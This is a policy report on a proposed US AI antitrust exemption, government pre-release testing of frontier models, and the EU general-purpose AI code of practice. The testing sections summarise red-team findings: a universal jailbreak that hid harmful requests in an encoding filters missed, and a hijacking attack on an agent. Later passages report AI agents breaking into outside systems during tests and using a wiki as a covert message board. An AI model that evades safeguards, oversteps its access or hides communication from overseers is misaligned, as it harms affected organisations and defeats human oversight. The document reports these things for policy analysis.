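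- AI improves itself, or helps other AI improve, in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of the first four.
- Unauthorised access to AI creates a substantial risk of any of the other five, or benefits one of the four countries.

The list is broad, but it leaves out ordinary product faults. For example, developers couldn't use the exemption to work together on wrong drug doses given by the 40-person firm's hospital assistant.

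The bill would let companies share information about a covered risk and help one another with software, data or staff. They would have to act in good faith and exclusively for security, though an "insubstantial part" of the action could have another purpose. A company that received information would have to use it for security and have reasonable internal controls against other uses. A developer that passed a list of suspicious accounts to its sales team would therefore lose its protection.

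Companies could also agree to delay or limit the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI. Testing can itself be risky, as the Hugging Face accident began during a test. Before the delay starts, the companies must send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction.

The notice requirement is weak. The department doesn't have to approve the delay, and the companies don't have to wait for a reply. The bill doesn't limit how long a delay can last or require an end date, and it doesn't require any checks that the companies are doing the promised safety work. The notice is also secret, so customers might never learn why a new model was late. The department may use the notice only to decide whether to seek an injunction.

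The exemption is an affirmative defence, so people can still sue, and the companies must show that they more likely than not acted in good faith and only to reduce a covered risk. If they fail to show this, the Attorney General can ask a court to stop the agreement. If they succeed, the Attorney General can still have it stopped by showing that it is reasonably likely to increase covered security risks overall, but not by showing only that it raises prices for customers.

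Senator Adam Schiff's office, in its summary *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, describes the bill's safeguards as somewhat stronger than they are. According to the summary, boycotts stay illegal and companies must give notice before "any coordinated action". But the bill's explicit rule against boycotts applies only to the sharing clause, and its notice requirement applies only to delays. If the three largest developers jointly cut off a customer they suspected of distillation, they couldn't rely on the sharing clause, but they might argue that they were agreeing to limit the "use" of AI. A court might well reject that argument, and Congress could rule it out by applying the boycott rule to both clauses.

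### The 2015 cybersecurity law

Supporters present the bill as an extension of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Justice Department and the FTC had issued a joint statement on threat sharing in April 2014, but as Just Security notes, Congress still thought a statute was necessary, and the law took effect 20 months later. It may not have greatly changed what companies could legally do, but it made the limits much clearer.

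| | 2015 act | Schiff–Banks bill |
|---|---|---|
| Information and assistance | Protected for cyber threats | Protected for six AI risks |
| Agreements to delay products | Not covered | Protected after notice |
| Exchanges it expressly refuses to permit | Prices, costs, customer lists and future competitive plans | Prices and costs, under the sharing clause |
| Expiry | Originally September 2025 | None |

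The comparison supports the sharing clause well. It does little to support the delay clause, because companies in 2015 wanted to warn each other about attacks and did not need to keep products off the market. Developers would have to discuss some future plans to agree on a delay, and compare some customer records to stop a distillation campaign. That may explain why the AI bill leaves both off its list, but the omission makes the rules on internal controls and purpose more important.

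### The attempt to use the defence bill

The sponsors first tried to attach their proposal to larger bills. Latta's version is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), dated 18 June. On 13 July, Schiff and Banks submitted a similar amendment to the Senate's defence authorisation bill for 2027, according to the Congressional Record (2026). The Senate ordered it to lie on the table, so senators had not voted on it but could take it up later.

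The bill of 23 July is more favourable to companies that want to delay their models than the June and July amendments were. Those amendments protected the exchange of information or assistance to coordinate "strategies" for a delay, which a court could have read as covering the discussions but not the final agreement. The bill expressly allows companies to "coordinate or enter into agreements". The notice goes only to the Justice Department, whereas under Latta's amendment it also went to the FTC. Latta's version would have removed the exemption if either agency determined that the companies were acting in bad faith or being unreasonably anticompetitive. Under the newer bill, a court decides whether the companies have proved their defence.

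In *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, Gold (2026) reported on 17 September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier that year. It apparently did not survive the negotiations that followed.

If the separate Schiff–Banks bill does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both houses in the next Congress, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The bill has leading supporters in both parties, so it could still pass under a new majority, but new committee leaders may want a broader AI law instead.

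### Three developers and a 60-day delay

Suppose three large developers have new models that are unusually good at attacking power grids, and they agree not to release them for 60 days while testers look for ways to prevent misuse. A smaller rival, about 90 days behind, declines to join. Under today's law, the agreement might well be illegal per se. If the Schiff–Banks bill became law, the agreement's legality would depend on what the three developers did.

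| What the three developers do | Protected? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Share the results of their grid-attack tests | Yes, if they act in good faith | The results concern a covered risk |
| Notify the Justice Department, then hold the models back for 60 days | Yes, if they prove an exclusive security purpose | This is what the delay clause is for |
| Start the delay and send the notice a week later | No, at least for the first week | They must give notice first |
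| Agree to keep prices up during the delay | No | This does nothing to reduce the risk |
| Delay a harmless voice feature as well | Probably not | It has no clear connection with the grid |
| Persuade a cloud company to refuse chips to the rival until it joins | Probably not | They would struggle to prove that they had no commercial motive |

The delay would hurt the three developers' sales by cutting the time they have better models than the rival from 90 days to 30. This gives them a motive to press the rival to join. If they don't press it, the rival gains customers and has little to sue over. Business customers have a better claim. The 40-person hospital firm, for example, might have to use an inferior model for two more months, although it could switch to the rival.

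Suppose customers could show that the delay cost them $50 million, which would triple to $150 million in damages. If the developers' lawyers see a 50% chance of losing under current law, the expected cost is $75 million. If the bill cuts that chance to 20%, the expected cost falls to $30 million plus legal fees, but a cautious lawyer might still advise against the agreement.

The Justice Department could also go to court. It might argue that the delay made the grid less safe because attackers would use the rival's less-tested model instead. The developers would reply that the rival's model was less capable. A judge would have to decide between two predictions about technology that even its developers don't fully understand, and the 60 days might end before the judge ruled.

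### Security and the protection of incumbents

The case for the exemption is strongest on distillation. According to the summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, Anthropic found Chinese laboratories using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, so developers would have a better chance of spotting such a campaign if they compared records. The summary lists Google and the health-care ISAC among the supporters.

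Just Security also makes a case for joint delays. If several American developers have similar models, a Chinese laboratory needs access to only one of them to start distilling, so restricting a model to trusted customers achieves little unless the other developers do the same. Developers might also want to give government testers more time but fear losing sales while they wait. These are reasonable arguments for some coordination, but not for delays with no maximum length or notices that the public never sees.

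Critics suspect that the leading companies want protection from competition. In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, though he was talking about regulation rather than this bill. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes the same accusation against Amodei's proposals. Karpf accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He also points out that Amodei's company was ahead of its competitors when it asked everyone to slow down.

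Smaller developers that publish open models also fear that safety rules will strengthen the large companies with closed models, Fortune (2026) reported in August. Only a handful of companies were present when US officials discussed the framework for the most capable models.

The worked example suggests that a purely voluntary delay is a poor way to protect the leaders, because it helps a rival that stays out. The suspicion is most justified if the leaders can force the rival to join, or if nobody else is close enough to take their customers. Even then, they may sincerely believe that the delay makes everyone safer. Congress could reduce the danger of abuse by publishing a short version of each notice, limiting each delay to a fixed period and protecting companies that refuse to take part.

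US antitrust enforcers have been cautious about cooperation between AI companies but have not ruled it out. In April 2026, Omeed Assefi, the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said the division was monitoring such collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*. Assefi was open to "creative solutions" but wanted to protect the division's core mission. The Trump administration promised that same month to help companies coordinate against distillation, according to Just Security. Developers could reasonably conclude that the government wants them to cooperate against distillation, but not that it would accept an agreement to delay models.

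The EU's competition chief has a more fundamental objection, that competition reduces the risks of AI. This argument is least convincing for dangers such as an attack on a power grid, where most of the victims aren't the developers' customers. In any case, Congress cannot exempt developers from European law, so three companies that agreed to delay a model worldwide could have a defence in an American court and still face a fine from the European Commission.

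### Talks, guidance or a binding rule

Hanley and Rao, who call the request for an exemption a ruse, want companies to hold structured safety talks until "real leadership arrives in Washington". Under existing law, developers could compare test methods and exchange technical facts about dangerous capabilities, with a lawyer present to stop any discussion of prices or release dates. Each company would then decide for itself whether to delay a model. These talks would help a developer that didn't know about a danger, but they can't reassure one that knows about it and fears losing customers if it alone slows down.

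Most of the antitrust experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed an exemption, and several wanted official guidance instead. Just Security answers that guidance doesn't stop private plaintiffs. The Buist case supports this answer, because consumers brought it without needing a federal agency to agree. The bill would give more protection, since it uses the 2015 act's definition of antitrust law, which includes state laws. But the companies would still have to defend themselves in court.

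Guidance from the agencies is probably enough to get companies to share more technical information, which already carries little legal risk. It would be a poor basis for a joint delay, because the agencies can't change how courts treat limits on output. Felstead wants guidance but opposes a general exemption for AI companies, and thinks the cleanest solution is a binding law that makes developers stop when a model reaches a defined danger level.

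A binding law would also solve the problem of rivals that refuse to join an agreement. It would have to work for smaller developers too, because a 60-day delay would hurt a start-up with one product much more, relative to its size, than Google. The law might not cover foreign developers. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil and less to steal. That is probably true of laboratories that depend heavily on American models, but the effect would shrink as their own research improved.

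## Government testing of models before release

A rule that holds back dangerous models works only if someone can tell which models are dangerous. Developers test their own models, but they also earn money by releasing them, so some governments now run tests too. The UK's AI Security Institute opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Neither body can stop a release, but in June 2026 other parts of the US government restricted two Anthropic models already in use and got OpenAI to hold back its newest one.

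### From agreement to release

The developer and the testers first agree on what the testers can see, how they must protect it and what they can publish. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements with five developers. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports. In Britain, OpenAI signed a memorandum with the government in July 2025 that covers sharing technical information with the AI Security Institute. That December, Google DeepMind agreed to a joint research programme with the institute.

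If a chatbot with its usual safeguards refuses to explain how to grow a virus, testers can't tell whether it could do so without them. Developers therefore frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST.

| What testers get | What they can find out | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary interface | How the model behaves with its safeguards on | Little, apart from an early look at the product |
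| A version without safeguards | What an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards | A leak of an unusually dangerous model |
| Details of the filters and monitors | Where the safeguards are weakest | A leak of instructions for beating them |
| The weights | Whether someone could edit the refusals away | Theft of its most valuable asset |

CAISI concentrates on national security, so its testers are more interested in cyberattacks and biological weapons than in wrong drug doses. Experts from other agencies can join through the TRAINS Taskforce. Some testing can take place in classified facilities, where testers can use secret information about attackers.

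A short test can prove that a model has a weakness but not that it has none, because testers may not have time to find rare failures. For example, a jailbreak that works once in 200 tries has only a 39% chance of turning up in 100 tries, and testers need about 600 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it.

The testers report privately to the developer, which decides what to fix and when to release the model. They may publish some results later, without the details that would help an attacker.

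### What the tests have found

In autumn 2024, the two governments ran their first joint test, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers gave it 40 hacking challenges. It solved 32.5%, slightly fewer than the best model they compared it with. In most cases, publicly known jailbreaks got past the safeguards tested. The joint report described the testing period as limited without giving its length. It came out in November, four weeks after Anthropic released the model, and listed no changes Anthropic had made as a result of the test.

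CAISI's July 2025 test of ChatGPT Agent, which uses a computer and websites on a person's behalf, had a much clearer effect. CAISI found two new security flaws that at first seemed harmless because of OpenAI's other defences. Its testers then combined them with a trick that hijacked the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. It could let an attacker control the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

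In 2025, both bodies also attacked the filters that Anthropic was developing to stop its Claude models from helping with biological weapons. With access to several prototypes, they found a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different requests. It hid harmful conversations in a code that the filters missed. Anthropic said it redesigned the filters to deal with the whole class of attack instead of blocking that one code.

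These last two cases are good evidence that government testers can find serious faults that a developer has missed. But the details come largely from the developers, which are more likely to publicise a fault they fixed than one they left alone. Better evidence of progress comes from the UK institute, which reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Finding one took its experts about 10 minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. Safeguards had improved, though perhaps mostly because of the developers' own work.

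In April 2026, the UK institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed it. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network also had nobody defending it.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of models that were still unreleased, and the UK institute had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. The two bodies have published detailed results for only a minority. Neither publishes a full list of the models it tested, how long it had for each, or which releases developers postponed because of its findings, so outsiders can't tell whether testing typically finds faults that are then fixed.

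### From voluntary tests to pressure

Within a few months of CAISI's new agreements, the US government went from asking developers for tests to deciding who could use their models.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What it rested on |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump orders agencies to design a voluntary review | An executive order, which binds the agencies but not the developers |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export controls, which are binding |
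| 26 June | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to about 20 approved companies | A government request |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls on Anthropic | Its own decision, after talks with the company |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone | Government clearance |
| 4 August | Leading developers accept the review framework | A voluntary arrangement that remains unpublished |

Trump had been due to sign the order on 21 May but postponed it because he disliked parts of the text, Roll Call (2026) reported. The final version is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under it, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic spying and code-breaking, uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model can give the government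 access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. The public may wait longer. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

On paper, a developer can refuse, because the order expressly doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or government clearance before release. The order also gives CAISI a minor role, since the Treasury, the NSA and the homeland security department lead the work and NIST is only consulted.

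Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its compulsory powers against Anthropic, which had released Fable 5 on 9 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government suspended access for foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, after researchers at Amazon identified a cybersecurity risk. A developer can't easily check the nationality of everyone who uses an online service, so a ban on foreigners can close the service to citizens too.

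The legal basis was probably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. When the restrictions ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that the models no longer needed special export licences, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. Under the act's regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, so an export law could affect a product sold at home.

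The controls lasted 18 days. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was then preparing to sell its shares to the public and that its latest valuation had passed $900 billion. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 averaged about $90 million a day. If a tenth of that depended on the two models, losing them for 18 days would cost about $160 million. Officials said they would lift the restrictions once Anthropic had dealt with their security concerns, and Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown negotiated with Lutnick. On 26 June, the department let selected government organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards against the risk that Amazon's researchers had found, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

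The government turned to OpenAI while Anthropic was still negotiating. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Sam Altman told employees that officials were approving access "customer by customer", Quartz (2026) reported. OpenAI released the model more widely 13 days after the preview began, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

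The request needed no legal force, because OpenAI could see what had just happened to Anthropic. Even if both models needed more testing, the way the government intervened was a problem. Anthropic faced a binding order with no published standard to meet, and OpenAI had no formal decision to challenge in court. The companies approved to use GPT-5.6 also got a 13-day head start on their competitors. Project Glasswing had given some firms a similar advantage in April, but Anthropic chose those participants, whereas the government had the final say over access to GPT-5.6.

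### A framework that few people have read

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House finished its voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline but wouldn't say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others accepted it three days later. Fortune reported that the thresholds and the list of covered models remain secret. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but didn't name the companies taking part, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

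Protect Democracy, a campaign group, had requested the framework under freedom of information law and then sued. The government released 132 pages in September, but Marcus found almost nothing of substance in them (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). Euronews reported that leading companies signed a "morally binding" accord at the White House at the end of that month to police themselves (*AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting*, 2026). The accord gives outsiders no way to check whether the companies keep to it.

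The government has good reason to keep its test questions secret, but that doesn't justify hiding the rest of the framework, such as who decides, how long a review takes and how a developer can object. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that the big companies have read the rules while open-source developers were largely left out. A start-up with a strong new model has to guess whether the NSA will want to see it.

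### Small developers and open-weight models

None of CAISI's five partners is a small firm. This makes sense when testers have little time, because the most capable models usually pose the greatest risk of a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Governments fund the testers, and the UK institute's predecessor started with £100 million. Developers mainly contribute access and staff time. A large company can easily provide both, but a start-up might need to take several of its best engineers off its only product.

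The 30-day review, like a joint delay, could hurt a small developer more than a large one. Thirty days is about a third of the best closed models' lead over open-weight models, though a developer could save time if the review took place during its own final tests.

Testing before release is more valuable for open-weight models because the developer can't withdraw copies that people have downloaded. Governments can still learn a lot by testing after release, and they don't need anyone's permission. In September 2025, for example, CAISI published a test of models from DeepSeek, which had signed no agreement with it. When testers used a common jailbreak, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The result gave companies a reason to add safeguards before using that model, but it couldn't change the copies people already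 had.

The 40-person firm with the hospital assistant can't order a test from either government, but it can use Inspect, a tool for building and running tests that the UK institute released under an open licence in May 2024. Inspect works with a developer's API or with an open-weight model on the firm's own machines. Suppose the firm writes 1,000 questions about drug doses, each question and answer takes 2,000 tokens, and the average price is $10 per million tokens. Running the test would cost $20. Paying clinicians to write the correct answers would cost more, but the firm can reuse those answers whenever it changes models.

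NIST also set up a consortium in February 2024, which began with more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations. Its members worked on shared methods for measuring what models can do, attacking them to find faults, and managing risks. A small firm could join if it had expertise, data or products to contribute. It would hear early about new methods and could argue for ones it can afford. Membership doesn't include a test of the firm's own product.

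Some of the firm's customers may benefit more directly from the June order. It directs the homeland security department to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. It also creates a clearinghouse to check software flaws that AI finds and coordinate the distribution of fixes. If the clearinghouse works, a hospital will get fixes for its software without running a frontier model itself.

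### The Paris Call

Other governments have tried to agree on testing across borders. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron. It is weaker on testing, but AI companies signed it too.

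Six countries signed the Paris declaration at first: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK had joined them by the next day, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). It lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Japanese developer Sakana AI was on the first day's list, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), but is not on the Dutch one. Smaller developers are therefore much better represented in the declaration than in CAISI's agreements.

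The signatories agreed to build a common framework for testing models. They will publish results that aren't sensitive in a standard format and create a public collection of tests and findings. Frontier developers also promised to

- disclose what their models can do, their limits and their known risks
- support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk"
- be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use.

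The shutdown promise addresses a real danger, since the models that broke into Hugging Face hadn't been released. But developers can't shut down copies of an open-weight model on other people's machines, and they only acknowledged the risk that someone will remove the safeguards from those copies.

The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign the Paris Call. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still took part in the talks. China's absence matters more for testing than Google's, because Google already works with both CAISI and the UK institute. Chinese developers make some of the best open-weight models and have no comparable arrangement with either body.

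The French safety group CeSIA fairly complained that the declaration is weak. It has no deadlines, no common limits on risk and no penalties, and its promise on independent testing applies only as far as it fits "existing practices and arrangements". A developer that already lets governments test its models could reasonably conclude that it has nothing to change. The standard format for results is the most promising part, because the 40-person firm could use it to compare suppliers, but governments would have to publish enough results to make the comparison worthwhile.

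### Where testing is weak

A testing body that can't compel developers to cooperate has little bargaining power. In April 2024, Politico reported that several leading developers had yet to give the UK institute the access to unreleased models that the government thought they had promised. Testers can offer expert help in return for access, as in the ChatGPT Agent case, where they helped OpenAI with a dangerous flaw before criminals found it. Developers have the most reason to accept this exchange when a fault would embarrass them, and much less when a test might delay a profitable model.

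Export controls give governments far more power, but they are a crude way to get a model tested because they can shut down a whole product without specifying what the developer must fix. A law could instead require developers to provide access for a set number of days once a model passes a published threshold, and let them appeal. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models.

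Testers who depend on a developer's goodwill have a reason to soften their reports, since the developer could respond to a harsh one by giving them less time or access at the next test. Publishing reports on a fixed schedule would help, because a developer couldn't treat a single critical report as a hostile act. Testers can also buy ordinary access to a released model and repeat part of the test without asking the developer, although this is too late to catch faults that should have delayed the release.

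A short public record of each test would reduce the secrecy, as summary figures would for the Frontier Model Forum's warnings. It could list the model, the length of the test in days, the type of access, the severity of the faults and how many the developer fixed before release. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly calls for verifiable evidence in place of "institutional faith". Part of the purpose would be to help customers identify and reward safer models, even though developers might object that a bad record would hurt sales.

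Government testing bodies and AI developers also recruit from the same small group of people. Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's chief scientist, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Elizabeth Kelly, who led CAISI's predecessor when it signed its first agreements, later joined Anthropic. A tester hoping for a job at a developer may hesitate to criticise it, though neither of these moves is evidence of favouritism. Banning such moves would probably do more harm, because few people outside the leading companies know how to test a frontier model. Testers could instead stay off evaluations of a former employer for a year or two, and wait some months before joining a company whose models they had tested. Governments would have to pay well enough for people to accept those terms.

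## Codes of practice and regulatory sandboxes

Government testers can show a developer what is wrong with its model, but they don't decide what it must do to obey the law. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but it doesn't list the tests they must run. Regulators don't know enough about the models to fill in the details alone, and developers left to themselves might choose lenient rules. The two sides work out general rules together in codes of practice, and use regulatory sandboxes to determine how the rules apply to a single firm's product.

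### Drafting the EU code

The EU's code for general-purpose models comes from Article 56 of the AI Act, which requires the European Commission's AI Office to help industry and others draw up such codes. A code has to cover at least the duties in Article 53, which apply to all developers of general-purpose models, and the additional duties in Article 55 for models that pose systemic risk. Article 56 allowed the Commission to impose common rules if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025, so a developer that stalled the talks risked being bound by rules it had not helped write.

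The AI Office began with a public consultation, which drew almost 430 submissions, according to the European Commission. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that nearly 1,000 participants then joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024. They came from AI developers, smaller firms, universities, campaign groups and organisations of authors and publishers. Thirteen independent experts chaired four working groups and wrote the text. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and revised each one after taking comments in meetings and in writing. The final version was due by 2 May 2025 but came out on 10 July.

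In a two-hour meeting of 1,000 people, each person has about seven seconds to speak, so most participants could contribute little except written comments. Developers of general-purpose models also met the chairs in separate workshops. The 40-person firm with the hospital assistant would have had no place in those workshops because it builds on someone else's model.

### What signatories promise

The code has three chapters. The transparency chapter provides a standard form on which developers record facts about their models for regulators and for firms that build on those models. Under the copyright chapter, developers adopt a policy for obeying EU copyright law, keep their data-collecting software off websites that prohibit it, and give rights holders a way to complain. The third chapter, on safety and security, covers only the most advanced models, so it normally doesn't apply to small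 developers.

A developer that follows the third chapter first writes a safety framework setting out how it will assess risks and which ones it would find unacceptable. It then tests each model for four named dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It must also look for other systemic risks and, in most cases, bring in independent evaluators. By the time it releases the model, it must send the AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable.

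After a serious incident, a developer has two days to file a first report if its model seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It can give a fuller explanation later.

Signing the code changes how a developer proves that it obeys the law. *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, points out that the code creates no new binding duties and that a developer that refuses to sign still has to meet the Act's requirements. Signatories can meet those requirements by following the code, which should mean less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Developers that don't sign have to convince the AI Office that their own methods are good enough. The AI Office can still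 investigate signatories, but the Commission has to take their commitments under the code into account when setting a fine.

| Position | Developers | How they show compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in full | 21 firms, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and smaller ones such as Pleias and Black Forest Labs | By following the chapters that apply to them |
| Signed the safety and security chapter only | xAI | By other means for transparency and copyright |
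| Not on the list | Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, among others | By other means for every duty that applies |

The EU's AI code has fewer signatories than in August 2025, when Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported the first list. Meta had already refused to sign, arguing that the code went further than the AI Act. Chinese developers are also missing from the list, which matters to small firms that want an open-weight model. If the hospital firm switched to Kimi K3.1 Pro, it couldn't count on Moonshot to provide the standard form.

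Signatories also have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to discuss how to apply the code consistently. This gives them a say in how the code is interpreted, which Meta and the 40-person firm don't have.

A separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content had more than 180 signatories by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). One reason is that far more organisations offer AI products than train general-purpose models. Labelling a picture also costs much less than testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon.

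### Who influenced the text

In April 2025, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published an investigation into the drafting of the EU AI code of practice, based on interviews and lobbying papers. According to Euronews (2025), they found that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules for advanced AI. The groups accused firms including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI of getting privileged access, according to CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*. The European Writers' Council, which took part in the drafting, also criticised the procedure in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025).

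More complaints followed as the deadline approached. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access near the end. The two campaign groups had also complained about conflicts of interest in the drafting. According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), they took their complaint to the European Ombudsman in June 2025 because, they said, the Commission hadn't responded.

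The European Commission had defended the separate workshops from the start. Developers would have to follow the code, so they got extra meetings with the chairs, and the AI Office promised to share the minutes with everyone else, according to the Commission's call for participants. After the third draft, the chairs also planned sessions for campaign groups and for firms that build on other companies' models. Consulting developers more often is reasonable, since they know what a test costs and whether it is possible. But the minutes show other participants only what developers asked for, and the sessions for other groups were planned after the chairs had made most of the big choices.

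The second draft of the code listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that developers of the most advanced models always had to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of risks they only had to consider, and the final code doesn't include it among the four dangers it names. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that, between those two drafts, Meta called the second "regulatory overreach" in a confidential lobbying paper.

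This timing is consistent with successful lobbying but doesn't prove it, because the chairs were also hearing from governments and safety researchers, some of whom wanted a shorter list. The US government pressed for changes too. The companies also didn't get everything they wanted. The final code still requires outside evaluation in most cases, and Meta disliked it enough not to sign. The evidence therefore supports the complaint about unequal access better than the claim that access decided the content.

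The chairs said they had adjusted the second draft to reflect the size of the developer, and Article 56, as published by activeMind.legal, requires that reporting commitments also reflect it. This helps a small company that trains a model but does little for the hospital firm, which mainly needs more information from large developers.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after the rules began to apply. Models on the market before August 2025 have another year, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority.

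The Commission can increase the pressure on a developer in stages, though it need not use all of them:

1. It asks for documents and information.
2. It evaluates the model, or has independent experts do so, and can demand access.
3. It discusses the problem with the developer, which can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.
4. It orders the developer to fix the problem, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
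5. It imposes a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Based on Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, 3% of its annual revenue would be nearly $1 billion. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that developers also risk a fine if they refuse access to a model or answer a request misleadingly. The binding commitments at stage 3 could suit both the developer and the Commission, because the developer knows which fix will work and the Commission can punish the developer for not making one.

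Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative before August. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules, and that some developers of the most advanced models got questions about security, outside evaluators and monitoring. The AI Office left out some developers because it was already in close contact with them. A developer that talks to the regulator early can therefore avoid some formal demands, much as the code promised its signatories.

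OpenAI and Anthropic both had models that broke into other organisations' systems during tests, and both voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026). *KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026) also reported in October that the Commission had demanded information from the two companies.

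OpenAI's incident reports show how much the code leaves to a developer's judgement. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face accident. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, it did not report a May incident in which its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers made that case public in September. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks, and that it couldn't confirm they had tried to exploit security flaws. Reports conflict on whether OpenAI notified the AI Office of a third case, in which its agents used a German-language wiki as a message board. Euractiv reports that it didn't, while Cornelißen, citing Reuters, reports that it did.

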